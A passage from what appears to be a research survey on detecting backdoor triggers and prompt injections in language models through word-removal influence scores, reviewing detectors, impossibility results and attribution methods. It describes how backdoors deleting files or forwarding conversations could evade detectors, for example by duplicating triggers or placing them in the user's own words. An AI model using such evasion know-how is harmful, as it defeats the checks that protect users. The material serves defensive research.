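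The user's wording can also give the same text a different role. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared "Execute this request: Calculate 24 plus 76" with "Summarize this note: Calculate 24 plus 76." Only the first authorises the calculation, but an origin label alone would miss this difference because both versions come from the user. A simple classifier using a model's internal activations could distinguish the two roles with an AUROC of about 0.92, even when quotation marks gave misleading clues. Models therefore represent some information about whether text is an instruction or material to work on.

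### A trigger in the user's own words

The main limit of comparing sources is that a backdoor trigger can be part of the user's request. He, Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker can't alter the user's input or the model's weights. A backdoor violates the second assumption, and a user may type the trigger without knowing what it does.

Suppose a tampered agent receives "sudo Write a function that sorts a list of names" and proposes to delete the user's files. CausalArmor allows the deletion without computing any influence because the context contains no untrusted text. MELON's second run doesn't contain "sudo", so the agent doesn't propose the deletion there, and MELON therefore classifies it as intended by the user. AttriGuard keeps the user's words in its second run, so the agent proposes the deletion again and AttriGuard allows it.

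A document in the context wouldn't necessarily help CausalArmor. If the tampered model computed the influence scores, removing the request would also remove "sudo", and the detector would attribute the deletion to the user. The smaller scoring model doesn't have the backdoor, so "sudo" may have little effect on its probabilities, and its scores could miss the real cause of the action.

Origin is more useful when the trigger arrives on a web page. MELON's second run would still contain the page, so the agent would probably propose the deletion again and MELON would raise an alarm. AttriGuard might not, because its rewrite of the page could leave "sudo" in place, and the word can trigger the backdoor without looking like a command. These are predictions based on how the detectors work, since their evaluations covered prompt injection and not backdoors.

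Comparing sources also can't separate "sudo" from "heron", the word that makes the support assistant pass a conversation to a manager. A programmer types "sudo" and a customer types "heron", so both words come from users, and both strongly influence what the model does next. The relevant difference is who trained the model to react to each word, and the prompt doesn't show that.

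## The view that sensitivity cannot decide without outside assumptions

A prompt doesn't show who trained a model to react to "sudo" or "heron". Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that even with the complete training data, a defender can't distinguish a trigger from a naturally occurring feature without assuming something about what normal data look like or how attackers behave.

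### A trigger as one more feature

Khaddaj and colleagues study image classifiers. An attacker starts with a clean training set S and may alter a small fraction of it. They split S into a part to poison, S_P, and a part to leave alone, S_C. They also choose a trigger function τ, which pastes a pattern into an image and may change its label. The model then trains on S_C together with τ(S_P). The attack has to meet two conditions:

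- **Effectiveness:** the model gives the attacker's label to new images that contain the trigger.
- **Imperceptibility:** on images without the trigger, the model does about as well as one trained on clean data.

Natural features can meet both conditions too. In one demonstration, Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels correct. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the model more likely to label it "cat". A model could learn the same association from a collection in which many cats happened to wear hats. In another demonstration, an ordinary ImageNet model, trained on data nobody had tampered with, labels an unrelated picture "tennis ball" when a tennis ball is added to it.

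The reasoning behind these examples is general, although they don't amount to a theorem. Suppose a photographer takes pictures of cats in hats, and an attacker produces identical pictures by editing. A detector that receives only the training set must give the same result in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. This doesn't show that most triggers are this hard to find. For example, a small red square in the corner of a photograph is easy to find if the defender assumes that natural photographs rarely contain one.

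Khaddaj and colleagues look for the corresponding assumption in earlier defences. Some defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster inside the network, but an attacker who knows about the defence can prevent this. Others assume that the trigger is small, which is false if the trigger is a hat. A third group assumes that poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones, but an attack that leaves the labels correct can violate this.

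### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose one tied to the attacker's success. They define a feature φ as any yes-or-no property of an image, such as whether it contains a hat. Let g_φ(k) be the model's average performance on images with that feature when exactly k training images have it. The feature's strength is the gain from adding one more such image:

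s_φ(k) = g_φ(k + 1) − g_φ(k)

Adding a training picture of a rare dog breed helps a model recognise that breed, but adding one that contains grass changes very little. The assumption is that the trigger is stronger, by some margin, than any other feature that appears in the same number of training images.

The justification has two parts. First, the model shouldn't respond to the trigger with no poisoned images, and it should respond reliably with all p of them. The total rise, g_φ(p) − g_φ(0), is the sum of the p individual strengths, so at least one must be large. Second, a natural feature stronger than the trigger would itself make a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to remove the planted one first.

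However, a feature that is strong at some value of k may be weak at the value where the defender measures it. Khaddaj and colleagues poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and measured strength using models trained on random halves of the data. Each model saw about 1,250 poisoned images, so one more made no difference. The backdoor worked very well, but its measured strength was essentially zero, and strength identified the poisoned images with an AUROC of only 0.609. When the models trained on 30% of the data, the AUROC rose to 0.993. Redundant words in a prompt cause the same problem for leave-one-out influence.

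Khaddaj and colleagues turned the assumption into a defence. They trained 100,000 models on random subsets of the training data and estimated how much each training image affected the prediction for every other image. They then searched for groups of images that strongly supported one another, removed the highest-scoring 10% of images (20% in one test) and trained again. Across eight tests, accuracy on triggered images rose from as low as 11% to between 83% and 85%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Like Chen and Dai's ranking, this method always selects something to remove, even in a clean dataset.

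### From training sets to a single prompt

The indistinguishability argument also applies to prompts. Suppose two companies run support assistants with identical parameters, and both assistants forward a conversation to the same outside address when a customer writes "heron". In one company, the managers asked for this rule and the address belongs to their complaints service. In the other, a contractor slipped the rule into the training data to read customers' messages. The same prompt produces the same output distribution in both assistants, and therefore the same leave-one-out scores. Because the models are identical, no other measurement of them would distinguish the two cases either.

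The strongest-feature assumption carries over less well. Strength measures the effect of one more training example, while leave-one-out influence measures the effect of one word in one prompt. The test with 5% poisoning shows that a trigger can control a model's output and still have almost no measured strength. Mistakes are also more serious. Removing a harmless feature from a training set may lower accuracy by a few points, but removing "not", the most influential word in "Do not delete the backups", reverses the instruction.

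Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse a defender who has to judge a single input. They describe a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function f that answers each input with 0 or 1.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored function f* that differs from f on x* but agrees with it on all but a small fraction ε of inputs.
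4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

Defence is possible in this game because the trigger is random. Christiano and colleagues show that the defender can be reduced to guessing if the attacker knows the trigger x* before choosing f. The attacker can make f answer 1 on x* and 0 on everything else, and make f* answer 1 on some other random input instead. Either way, the defender almost always sees a function that singles out one random input, together with a different input that gets a 0, and cannot tell whether someone has added a special response or removed one.

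Treating the trigger as random is an outside assumption, because real attackers choose their own triggers. UNMASK similarly assumes that a trigger appears in a prompt regardless of the surrounding words. If the trigger is random and the defender has unlimited computing power, the defence is nearly certain to succeed when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. The VC dimension of a large language model is enormous.

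### Switches that nobody objects to

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues illustrate the argument with an everyday example. If a user writes "Respond Spanish:" before some text, the model answers in Spanish. This short phrase changes the whole response, much as a backdoor trigger does, but the effect isn't malicious. Models respond to a practically endless number of such phrases, so a search for arbitrary backdoors would produce many false alarms. Hughes and colleagues conclude that defence is impossible unless the defender knows the attacker's goal, at least for backdoors that leave the model's ordinary abilities and behaviour intact.

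Their experiments suggest that knowing the objective may still not be enough to find the planted word. They trained backdoors into six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, then added about 12,000 random vocabulary tokens, one at a time, to harmful requests and counted how often each token made a model comply. The planted trigger usually scored highly, but so did many tokens that nobody had planted. In Qwen3-4B, the trigger ranked only in the middle. Finding those other tokens is useful to a defender who wants to prevent harmful answers, but they are false leads for one who wants to know what an attacker did.

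Some developers build in switches that look even more like triggers. Qwen's *Quickstart*, the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, explains that users can add "/think" or "/no_think" to a message to turn the model's written-out reasoning on or off. The model follows the most recent switch in the conversation. A leave-one-out test should give "/no_think" a very high score, because removing it can add a long passage of reasoning to the response. The switch is also unrelated to most requests and works in nearly all of them, so tests of context fit or of transfer to other prompts would probably flag it too.

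Only the documentation shows that this switch is legitimate, and a defender would have to read it carefully. The switch applies to the first Qwen3 models but not to the later 2507 versions, each of which supports only one mode. Qwen also spells it "/nothink" elsewhere on the same page, so a detector with an exact list of approved words could wrongly flag a spelling the developer recommends.

### Why reducing sensitivity is no cure

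Training a model so that no single word can change its answer much would weaken triggers, but it would also weaken legitimate decisive words such as "not". *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) separates two ways a classifier can fail after a small change to its input. A model is too sensitive if its answer changes when the right answer stays the same, and too invariant if its answer stays the same when the right answer changes. In one of the paper's examples, altering 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, and models that are too invariant still classify it as a 3.

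Tramèr and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits that was mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of test images, to keep giving the original, correct label even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered images within this limit to try to turn one digit into another, then asked people to label the results. The classifier agreed with the human labels on roughly 60% of the images altered by a program and on only 12% of those altered by hand. The guarantee was mathematically correct, but it covered changes large enough to turn one digit into another.

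It is difficult to choose which changes a model should ignore. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect measure of distance is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Such a measure would always rate changes that preserve the label as smaller than changes that alter it, so anyone who had it could label a new image by finding the nearest labelled one. By the same reasoning, a perfect rule for which words may change an answer would require knowing the right answers. The proof covers only perfect measures, so a rough rule can still be useful.

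The same trade-off appears in text. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) trained BERT, an older language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another and to give the same answer when synonyms replaced words. Attacks using synonyms then succeeded 11% of the time, down from 36% with ordinary training. But attacks that replaced one word with its opposite, which succeed when the model fails to change its answer, succeeded 63% of the time, up from 56%. When Chen and colleagues trained the model on both kinds of change, treating synonyms as harmless and antonyms as important, both success rates fell below those of ordinary training, to about 26% for synonyms and 34% for antonyms. The trade-off eased because they had specified which changes should affect the answer.

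Current models are often not sensitive enough to negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the question contained a simple negation. Yoon and colleagues reduced negation errors with a training objective that deliberately makes "not" more influential, requiring a larger shift in the model's preferences when it was more confident of the original answer.

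### What undetectable backdoors rule out

Cryptography provides the strongest results against detection. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm wants a way to get any application approved with a slight change, such as to the last digits of the requested amount. Whether the bank can detect this depends on what it can inspect.

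If the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, the firm can hide a backdoor in any classifier. The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. The firm adds a check for a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. The backdoored classifier decides as the original does unless one part of the application is a valid signature of the rest. Without the key, no efficient search can find an application on which the two classifiers disagree.

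If the bank can also read the classifier's parameters, the proof covers only two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer. It assumes that certain mathematical problems, such as the lattice problems behind some modern encryption, are hard to solve. The firm can use the agreed training method and data, and tamper only with the random numbers.

Later work covers more kinds of model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to networks scrambled by indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique for hiding how a program works. It also describes a version for language models, but calls its constructions "purely theoretical". *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers deep networks with a fixed random first layer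 and some other restrictions. Even a detector with unlimited computing power can't reliably distinguish these backdoored networks from clean ones. The backdoor makes very different inputs produce almost the same output, so searching for unusually influential words would target the wrong kind of failure.

Most of these theorems rule out a general guarantee, before a model is used, that it is clean. A leave-one-out detector has an easier task in one respect, because it examines the prompt that contains the trigger. If the trigger were a digital signature of the whole prompt, deleting any word would invalidate it and restore the normal answer. Every word would then have a large influence, and a detector could notice this from the raw scores but not from z-scores.

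A detector that sees the triggered input can still fail. Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient method can win their game against every function that a circuit of moderate size can compute. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a related result that, for some models, no filter can separate harmful prompts from innocent ones if it is much faster than the model and can't see inside it. Both results concern specially constructed cases, so they don't show that detectors usually fail against the backdoors people actually plant.

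Attackers who can only poison training data also have less power than these theorems allow. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors planted through the labels of poisoned examples. If training can teach the model when to misbehave, a defender with full access to the model and equally many labelled examples can use the same training to learn the rule. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on one secret position, the attacked models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. When it depended on secret weights for all 16 positions, neither the attacked models nor the reconstructions did better than guessing. But the defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, so this method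 doesn't help to recognise the first triggered prompt.

### Which outside information would decide

Builders of practical detectors can accept the indistinguishability argument and reply that their detectors use outside assumptions. UNMASK assumes that a trigger fits its context badly, CausalArmor that a tool's text has less authority than the user's request, and BEAT that the attacker wants to switch off refusals. These assumptions often hold because attackers want rare triggers and harmful outputs. UNMASK's success is therefore compatible with Khaddaj and colleagues' argument. It counts against the stronger claim by Hughes and colleagues, because Wang and colleagues gave the detector no information about the attacker's goal.

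These assumptions are least reliable for legitimate words that resemble triggers, such as "heron" and "/no_think", and against attackers who know which assumption to violate. More information about the model would only partly help. If "sudo" had a large influence in the deployed model and none in a trusted earlier copy, the defender would know that later training created it. But the same comparison would also flag a company's legitimate "heron" rule, and it would miss a prompt injection that works on both copies.

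The most useful information would be a statement of what the prompt's words ought to do, written by someone entitled to decide. For the examples so far, it might look like this:

| Word | Permitted effect | Where the permission comes from |
|---|---|---|
| not | Reverses the instruction | The ordinary meaning of the user's sentence |
| /no_think | Turns off written-out reasoning | The developer's documentation for that version |
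| Graded | Makes the assistant refuse to help | The teacher's rule |
| heron | Passes the conversation to a manager | The company's record of approved rules |
| sudo, in a request for a sorting function | None | No one has approved an effect |

Leave-one-out sensitivity becomes useful evidence when there is a statement of how each word may affect the output. The detector removes a word, observes how the output changes, and checks that change against the statement. A list of approved words would not be enough, because an attacker could attach a backdoor to one of them. If "/no_think" were on the list and a backdoor made it cause the model to delete files, a detector that checked only the list would miss it.

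Nobody can write a complete statement for every possible prompt, since that would mean specifying the right answer to each one. A short list of effects that always need an explicit request is more realistic, and could include deleting files, sending data to outsiders and switching off refusals. It would catch the "sudo" that deletes files during a request for a sorting function, but it would miss a backdoor that makes a model slightly favour one company's products. It could flag the two identical assistants that forward conversations after "heron", but someone would still have to check each company's records to find out who had approved the rule.

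## Does removing a word measure what the word does?

A detector has to measure a word's effect before it can compare that effect with what the word is allowed to do. Nearly all the detectors described so far remove some text, or weaken it in AttriGuard's case, and attribute the change in the output to that text. But the model still responds to the rest of the prompt, so the result depends on what, if anything, the tester puts in place of the removed text.

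### What goes in the gap

There are four common choices, shown here for the three running prompts.

| Word | Deletion | Masking | Neutral replacement | Sampled replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | Do delete the backups. | Do ___ delete the backups. | No neutral word fits. | Usually "not" again |
| Priya | Email the signed contract to. | Email the signed contract to ___. | Email the signed contract to someone. | Email the signed contract to Tom. |
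| sudo | Write a function that sorts a list of names. | ___ Write a function that sorts a list of names. | Hello Write a function that sorts a list of names. | Please Write a function that sorts a list of names. |

Even if "not" and "Priya" get equal scores under deletion, the scores measure different things. Deleting "not" leaves a fluent prompt with the opposite meaning, so the score compares the model's response to a prohibition with its response to a command. That is close to what most people would mean by the effect of "not". Deleting "Priya" leaves an unfinished sentence, and a sensible response would be to ask who should receive the contract. Part of that score therefore measures how the model responds to an incomplete request. Replacing "Priya" with "Tom" keeps the request complete, and the model writes much the same email to somebody else.

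Neutral replacement works for names, because "someone" fills the gap without naming anybody, but it doesn't work for negation. In an instruction not to delete the backups, replacing the negation with "now" produces a command to delete them, while replacing it with "never" keeps the prohibition.

Deleting a word measures its effect best when the word is an inserted trigger. Removing the trigger "sudo", for example, leaves exactly the prompt the user would otherwise have written, so the comparison is fair. Removing a legitimate decisive word is more likely to damage the prompt, and if that damage adds to the sensitivity score, it will mostly raise the scores of legitimate words.

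Deletion also shifts the position of every later word and can change how the text splits into tokens. To avoid this, *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) keeps the word in place but stops the model from attending to it. The block has to apply both while the model reads the prompt and while it answers, because otherwise the model's representations of later words may already contain some information from the hidden word.

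### Prompts unlike the training data

*Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) describes a classifier that treats ungrammatical text as negative. It correctly labels "It 's a masterpiece." as positive. Removing "masterpiece" leaves "It 's a .", which it labels as negative, but removing a word with no sentiment could have the same effect if the result is ungrammatical. In a negative review, removing a word might change nothing. The scores would then reflect the classifier's response to ungrammatical text instead of what it learned about praise and criticism.

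Removing a word may create an out-of-distribution prompt, one unlike anything the model saw in training. The model's response may then reveal little about how it uses the word in normal text.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, point out that when a model's prediction changes after a word is replaced, the replacement clearly caused the change. But they object that a model's predictions on unfamiliar inputs depend partly on accidents such as its random starting weights. Suppose a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative. Masking the word leaves only the mask symbol, so every word's score depends on the model's prediction for a symbol that never appeared in its training data for this task.

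To compare methods of removal, Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and its successor RoBERTa on each of two classification tasks. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and treated lower accuracy as a sign that the altered text was less familiar to the model. Mask symbols and blocked attention worked best. Deletion was up to 4.7 percentage points worse than the best method for RoBERTa on film reviews, and sampled replacement was regularly more than 10 points worse. The result for sampled replacement is hard to interpret because filling half of a review with plausible new words can change its real sentiment, and the classifier should then change its answer.

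Training models on additional copies of the data with most of the words removed lowered ordinary accuracy by an average of 0.7 points but raised accuracy on incomplete text by up to 22.9 points. It also almost eliminated the differences between methods of removal.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) developed this idea by masking anywhere from none to all of the words in half of each training batch. Across 16 datasets, this did not reduce RoBERTa's ordinary performance. The paper then masked words in order of their attribution scores and measured how much faster accuracy fell than with a random order. On film reviews, the result was 51.6 for leave-one-out scores, 31.8 for integrated gradients (which average gradients between an empty input and the real one) and 12.2 for plain gradients.

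This is good evidence that leave-one-out can be faithful when a model is used to missing words, although a test that masks words favours scores computed by masking. Much of the advantage also came from recording whether each word supported or opposed the prediction. When Madsen and colleagues ranked words only by the size of their effect, which is all that KL divergence measures, leave-one-out fell to 16.6.

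Masked diffusion models are trained on text with gaps, but ordinary chat models usually aren't. Retraining a suspect model to handle gaps might alter the backdoor the defender wants to find.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how strange such gaps look to two versions of Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned to classify film reviews and one trained to follow instructions. They removed the 10% to 50% of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest, and counted a result as out of distribution if the model found it less probable than 99% of the original sentences. These are the rates for tokens chosen by an erasure method, which is a form of leave-one-out:

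| What replaced the tokens | Fine-tuned version | Instruction-following version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | 2.3% | 32.8% |
| Blocked attention | 0.1% | 62.6% |
| Mask symbol | 0.5% | 93.3% |
| Symbol for an unknown word | 1.8% | 97.3% |
| Text written by another language model | 0.9–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |

Deletion disrupted the instruction-following model less than the other crude methods did, whereas Hase and colleagues recommended mask symbols for BERT. The difference makes sense because BERT's original training used masked text. Removing a single word should also disturb a model much less than removing up to half of the text.

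Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh then ranked attribution methods by how few tokens each had to change to flip the model's answer. For the instruction-following model, the rankings agreed well when different language models wrote the replacements, but poorly between the other kinds of replacement. The choice of replacement could therefore change which attribution method a researcher judges most faithful.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, found the same dependence in seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of tokens that an attribution method considered most important and either deleted the others or replaced them with tokens from other examples. They checked how often the kept tokens preserved the model's prediction better than 50 random selections of the same size. For Llama-3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, tokens chosen by attention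 scores beat the random selections 86.4% of the time with deletion but only 42.6% with replacement. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, the figure was about 77% with either method. Switching between deletion and replacement changed whether there was evidence of faithfulness in 5 of 28 comparisons.

Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient scores rather than leave-one-out, but random selections like theirs would be a useful check on leave-one-out too. A large drop in the probability of a response shows little if removing a random word causes a similar drop. UniGuardian's z-scores include a version of this check, because they compare each masked copy of a prompt with other masked copies of it. Every copy contains about the same number of mask symbols, so much of the effect of the symbols themselves should cancel out.

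A method's performance can also depend on whether the test deletes words or inserts them. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) introduces a method that came second with Llama and third with Mistral when the test deleted words in order of importance, but did slightly worse when the test inserted them. The paper suggests that the method spreads importance over many words, so a little noise can change their order.

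### Averaging over possible replacements

To solve the masterpiece problem, Harbecke and Alt had a language model fill the gap, for example with "classic" or "failure". A word's score is the probability of the correct label with the original word, minus the average probability with the replacements, weighted by how likely each replacement is. These scores often differed from those produced by deletion, with average correlations of 0.60, 0.52 and 0.25 on three tasks. The lowest correlation was for judging whether a sentence is grammatical, where deleting a word can change the correct answer. A low correlation shows that the methods measure different things, but not which is more faithful.

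Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, apply the same idea to generated text and average over the entire vocabulary instead of a sample. For a response R, the score is

score = log P(R | prompt) − log Σ P(R | prompt with w in the gap) × P(w | other words)

where the sum runs over every token w. A chat model doesn't directly give the probability of w from the words on both sides, so Shilpika and colleagues use Bayes' rule. They multiply the probability of w after the earlier words by the probability of the later words once w is in place, then scale the results to add up to 1.

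Shilpika and colleagues tested the score on seven prompts and six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. In most cases it did better than, or nearly as well as, ordinary occlusion and four other methods. But it takes a lot of computation, up to two million evaluations for a 20-token prompt with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. They suggest using only the most probable replacements, which would require far fewer evaluations.

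The formula also limits a word's score to at most log(1/c), where c is the probability of the original word given the other words, as in the independence score that UNMASK uses. The limit holds because the original word is one of the possible replacements, so the sum can't be smaller than c × P(R | prompt).

With the values of c invented earlier for UNMASK, the maximum score is 0.22 nats for "not", 7.6 for "Priya" and 16.1 for "sudo". In the backups example, suppose the gap contains "not" 80% of the time and a word that permits deleting the backups the other 20%. The average probability of "keep" is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, so the score for "not" is log(0.9 / 0.76), or about 0.17 nats, compared with 1.50 from removing the word.

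This would help a detector, since a predictable "not" would rarely raise an alarm. But the score is low because a reader could have guessed the word, so removing it takes away little information. The model may still use the word. Averaging over replacements combines a word's influence with its predictability, which UNMASK measures separately. A negation that is hard to guess, such as the one in "I am not allergic to penicillin", could still score up to 3 nats if c is 0.05.

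### Tests with a known answer

Most of these studies had no independent way of knowing which words a model relied on. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted the decisive words themselves, much as an attacker plants a backdoor. They inserted new tokens into copies of real texts, let those tokens determine the label, and trained classifiers on a mixture of original and altered texts. These classifiers scored close to 100% on new texts with the planted tokens, while classifiers trained only on the original data scored 50%, so the planted tokens must have caused the difference.

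They planted three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, a single token determined the label. In the second, a token determined the label only if another special token was also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label, and neither was informative alone.

The table shows what share of the highest-ranked tokens in short film reviews were planted. The LSTM is the older type of network that Chen and Dai tested. LIME hides many random combinations of words and fits a simple linear model to the results, which makes it the closest of these methods to leave-one-out.

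| Model and method | One token | Token with a companion | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, size of gradient | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| BERT, LIME | 98% | 88% | 77% |
| BERT, gradient × input | 29% | 58% | 31% |
| LSTM, size of gradient | 95% | 50% | 51% |
| LSTM, LIME | 100% | 84% | 85% |
| LSTM, gradient × input | 100% | 76% | 92% |

LIME found single tokens almost perfectly and pairs fairly well. No method was best for both models, and success with one token didn't guarantee success with two. On average, LIME did worse when it deleted words than when it masked them. For BERT, the unknown-word symbol usually worked better than the mask symbol, perhaps because the classifier's task training included the unknown-word symbol but not the mask symbol.

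Bastings and colleagues didn't test leave-one-out, but in principle it should do well on all three of their shortcuts, since removing any planted token breaks the rule. It might fail if the rest of a review already supported the same label. They checked a version of this concern by planting shortcuts that contradicted the original label, and their methods gave very similar results. None of their shortcuts included a spare token that could satisfy the rule when another was missing, which is the case where leave-one-out works worst.

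### When two words share an effect

Suppose two words, A and B, can make a model give a particular response. In the table, 1 means the model gives that response and 0 means it doesn't.

| A | B | Either word suffices | Both words are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 1 | 1 |
| Present | Absent | 1 | 0 |
| Absent | Present | 1 | 0 |
| Absent | Absent | 0 | 0 |

A leave-one-out test starts with the full input and removes one word at a time. Suppose the input contains two words, A and B, that trigger a response. If either word is enough, removing A changes nothing because B is still there, and the same is true of B. Both words score 0, although they are jointly responsible for the response. If both are needed, removing either one stops the response, so each scores 1 and the scores add up to 2 for a total effect of 1.

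"Do not, under any circumstances, delete the backups" is a milder example of the first case. Without "under any circumstances", the prompt is still a prohibition. Without "not", it becomes "Do, under any circumstances, delete the backups", which is so odd that a model may respond as if the negation were still there. Suppose the probability of keeping the backups is 0.95 with the full prompt, 0.9 without the phrase, 0.7 without "not" and 0.2 without either. Removing the phrase then lowers the log-probability by 0.05 nats, removing "not" lowers it by 0.31, and removing both lowers it by 1.56. Removing "not" from the shorter prompt, "Do not delete the backups", lowers it by 1.50. Adding the phrase therefore makes the prohibition slightly more effective but reduces the score for "not" from 1.50 to 0.31.

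An attacker can use the same effect to hide a trigger by repeating it. If either copy of "sudo" in "sudo sudo Write a function that sorts a list of names" is enough to activate the backdoor, each copy scores close to zero and the prompt looks harmless. Removing all copies of a word together solves this without extra computation, but it doesn't help if the attacker has planted two different triggers and uses both in the same prompt.

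UniGuardian masks several words at once, but it may not mask both triggers together. In the earlier example of a 118-word prompt, the chance that at least one copy masks two particular words is only about 19%. UniGuardian's good results with "cf" and "bb" suggest that removing one trigger noticeably changed the model's probabilities even when the other remained. The table above allows only 0 or 1, so it can't show partial effects.

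Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a joint effect among its causes. A word's Shapley value is its average effect when words join the prompt one at a time, taken over every possible order. For two words, it is

value of A = ½ (D_A + D_AB − D_B)

where D_A is the drop from removing A, D_B the drop from removing B, and D_AB the drop from removing both. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, use this formula to divide responsibility for a model's response between an image and the accompanying text.

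In the truth table, each word gets a value of ½ whether either word suffices or both are needed. In the doubled prohibition, "not" gets 0.90 nats and the phrase gets 0.65, which add up to the full 1.56 apart from rounding. Shapley values therefore reveal shared influence that leave-one-out misses, but they don't show how the words work together. An interaction score does:

interaction = D_AB − D_A − D_B

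The effect of removing both words, minus the sum of the effects of removing each alone, is 1 when either word suffices and −1 when both are needed. For the doubled prohibition it is about 1.20 nats, so the two parts largely duplicate each other.

Testing pairs of words or computing Shapley values takes many more model runs than leave-one-out. For a 30-word prompt, leave-one-out takes 31 runs, testing every pair adds 435, and exact Shapley values require a run for every combination of words, which is more than a billion. Testing pairs isn't always enough, because an attacker who uses three interchangeable triggers still has one left after a detector removes two.

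Researchers usually estimate Shapley values from a sample of combinations, which can work poorly. In Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's tests, one such method, KernelSHAP, was barely better than choosing tokens at random. On film reviews with the fine-tuned model, they had to mask an average of 44.1% of the tokens in KernelSHAP's order, compared with 44.6% in random order and 35.5% in the order given by simple erasure. Many of the combinations also leave out most of the prompt, which makes the out-of-distribution problem worse. For example, the effect of "not" might be measured in unnatural text such as "Do not the backups".

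### Using a smaller model to save time

Liu and colleagues' AttriBoT speeds up leave-one-out scoring by using a smaller model from the same family to estimate how much each sentence contributed to the large model's answer. On questions that require several Wikipedia passages, the scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those of a 70-billion-parameter one, and a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. The ten sentences selected by the 8-billion-parameter model included 85% of those with unusually high scores in the large model.

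AttriBoT can also remove whole paragraphs first and examine only the most influential ones in detail. This works because a paragraph's score was usually close to the sum of its sentences' scores, with a correlation of 0.97, so sentences in these texts seldom duplicated each other's effects. That may not hold for a prompt that repeats a prohibition, or for one in which an attacker has planted duplicates. Removing a whole paragraph would reveal two duplicate triggers in it, but removing its sentences one at a time could then miss both.

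Together with other techniques, these shortcuts made the calculation more than 300 times faster. The evidence is strong for sentences that supply facts, but it doesn't cover single words or models from different families. Yoon and colleagues found that models differ a good deal in how they handle "not". A small model could therefore underestimate the effect of a negation that a larger one follows correctly. CausalArmor goes further beyond this evidence by using a Gemma model to score actions that Claude proposes.

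## Are triggers more influential than ordinary decisive words?

Even with a perfect measure of each word's effect, influence alone would identify triggers only if they scored higher than the decisive words in ordinary prompts. Wang and colleagues tested this most directly by also running UNMASK without its independence score, so that a prompt's score was the influence of its most influential word.

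The table shows results for four "sudo" backdoors in the base model LLaDA, and averages for each base model over the 32 backdoors with rarer triggers such as "kerfuffle". The last column gives the trigger's median influence multiplied by its independence score. Independence never exceeds 1, so the median influence is at least as large as the value shown.

| What the trigger does | AUROC, influence alone | Detected at 5% false positives | Influence × independence (nats) |
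|---|---|---|---|
| Inserts a malicious command into code | 0.995 | 96% | 4.56 |
| Makes the reply toxic and negative | 0.924 | 67% | 3.36 |
| Makes the model comply with a harmful request | 0.725 | 2% | 1.14 |
| Adds the brand "Nike" to shopping advice | 0.503 | 5% | 0.08 |
| Produces a fixed sentence (rarer triggers) | 0.855–0.901 | 35–46% | 2.37–3.64 |

Influence alone is nearly enough to detect triggers for malicious code, but it is useless for the brand name, where the AUROC is 0.503. This result suggests that "sudo" usually had less influence than the strongest ordinary word, rather than the same influence as other words. The clean prompts are the triggered prompts without "sudo", so if another word has more influence than "sudo", it sets the score of both versions and the two scores are nearly equal.

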